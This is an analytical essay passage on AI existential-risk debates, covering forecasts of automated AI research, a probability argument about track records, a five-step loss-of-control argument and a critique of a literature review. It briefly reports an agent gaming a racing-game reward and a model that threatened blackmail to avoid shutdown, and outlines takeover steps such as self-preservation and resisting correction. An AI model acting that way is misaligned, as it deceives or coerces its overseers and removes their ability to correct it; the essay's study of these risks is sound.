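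In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that, according to OpenAI's November figures, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. An "intern" that completed fewer than half of its research tasks unaided could still be useful. OpenAI said that people remained central to AI development.

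Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed. He reads METR's estimate as putting Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and says a naive extrapolation gives less than a year until AI can fully improve itself. He lists reasons why that might not happen, including errors in the estimates and bottlenecks that nobody has hit yet. Owen and Bye's result is a good reason to expect some bottlenecks. But in July 2025 Brookings saw no evidence that agents were close to doing AI research, and that would no longer be a fair assessment.

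### Why the record cannot settle extinction

The agent incident of July 2026 made it harder to call loss of control pure science fiction. No track record can show in advance whether a far more capable system would kill everyone.

Sceptics sometimes appeal to precedent. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* lists the population bomb, peak oil and other predicted catastrophes that never happened, and assumes that the people warning about AI are wrong too. Such a list is a fair reason to ask people who predict catastrophe for evidence, but it leaves out warnings that came true, such as those about a pandemic before 2020. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that the past is an unreliable guide to this technology, and compare waiting for clear signs of danger to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning.

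Some arithmetic supports their argument about precedent. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% per decade, spread evenly, would have given humanity a 96% chance of surviving the four years since ChatGPT. Someone who puts the risk at zero would have given it 100%. A reader who thought the two equally likely to be right in 2022 should now favour the optimist by only about 51 to 49. If the danger comes only from systems that do not exist yet, the four years should not change the reader's odds at all.

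This shows that a clean record is weak evidence of safety, not that it is evidence of danger. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are less convincing when they treat doubt about AI risk as an error to classify and correct. Someone who asks how a chatbot would go from giving bad advice to causing extinction deserves an explanation of how that could happen.

Swoboda and colleagues set out one such argument in five steps. First, people cannot specify exactly what they want. Second, almost any goal gives an AI reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Third, an AI that can improve itself may quickly become far more intelligent than people. Fourth, it then resists attempts to correct it. Fifth, it is too capable for people to regain control.

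Evidence for these steps is very uneven. The first is familiar to anyone who trains AI. Brookings, for example, describes an agent in a racing game that learned to collect points by going in circles instead of finishing the race. Tests have found a few cases that look like the second and fourth, including a model that threatened to expose a researcher's affair if he shut it down. METR's assessment is relevant to the third, but it describes nothing close to an intelligence explosion. There is no direct evidence for the fifth, because no existing system is capable enough to test it.

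Small disagreements about each step multiply into a large disagreement about the final probability. Someone who gives each of five steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 3%, while someone who gives each 80% gets 33%. That may be why reasonable people differ tenfold, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone who quotes the final number without the steps.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a related complaint in their review of 81 academic papers. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 papers, and removed duplicates and those that did not fit their criteria. At least two of them read each remaining paper.

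Bareis and colleagues found that many papers moved from discussing today's AI to discussing AGI without defining it, or assumed that machines would become conscious. Probability estimates were common, and the researchers think the numbers make guesswork look like measurement. One paper concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Several relied on a survey in which experts gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2061. When the survey's organisers asked a larger group in 2023, the date was 2047, which suggests that such estimates are not firm.

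Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible scenarios that policymakers should put first. Their criticism of the papers is persuasive, but a literature review cannot establish this conclusion, and they acknowledge that their databases do not cover every scientific view. They also wrongly credit Marc Andreessen with helping to put existential risk at the centre of US policy, when he thinks the risk is nonsense. Scepticism about the risk has had little rigorous treatment either, as Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any academic papers that systematically defend it.

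The review's strongest criticism is that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, electricity, money or politics that any advanced AI would need. In one exception, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that physical limits on chips and falling research productivity would stop AI from improving itself ever faster. Two years after the review's search, METR looked for bottlenecks of that kind at Anthropic and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The limits may lie further off, but Thorstad's claim was at least testable.
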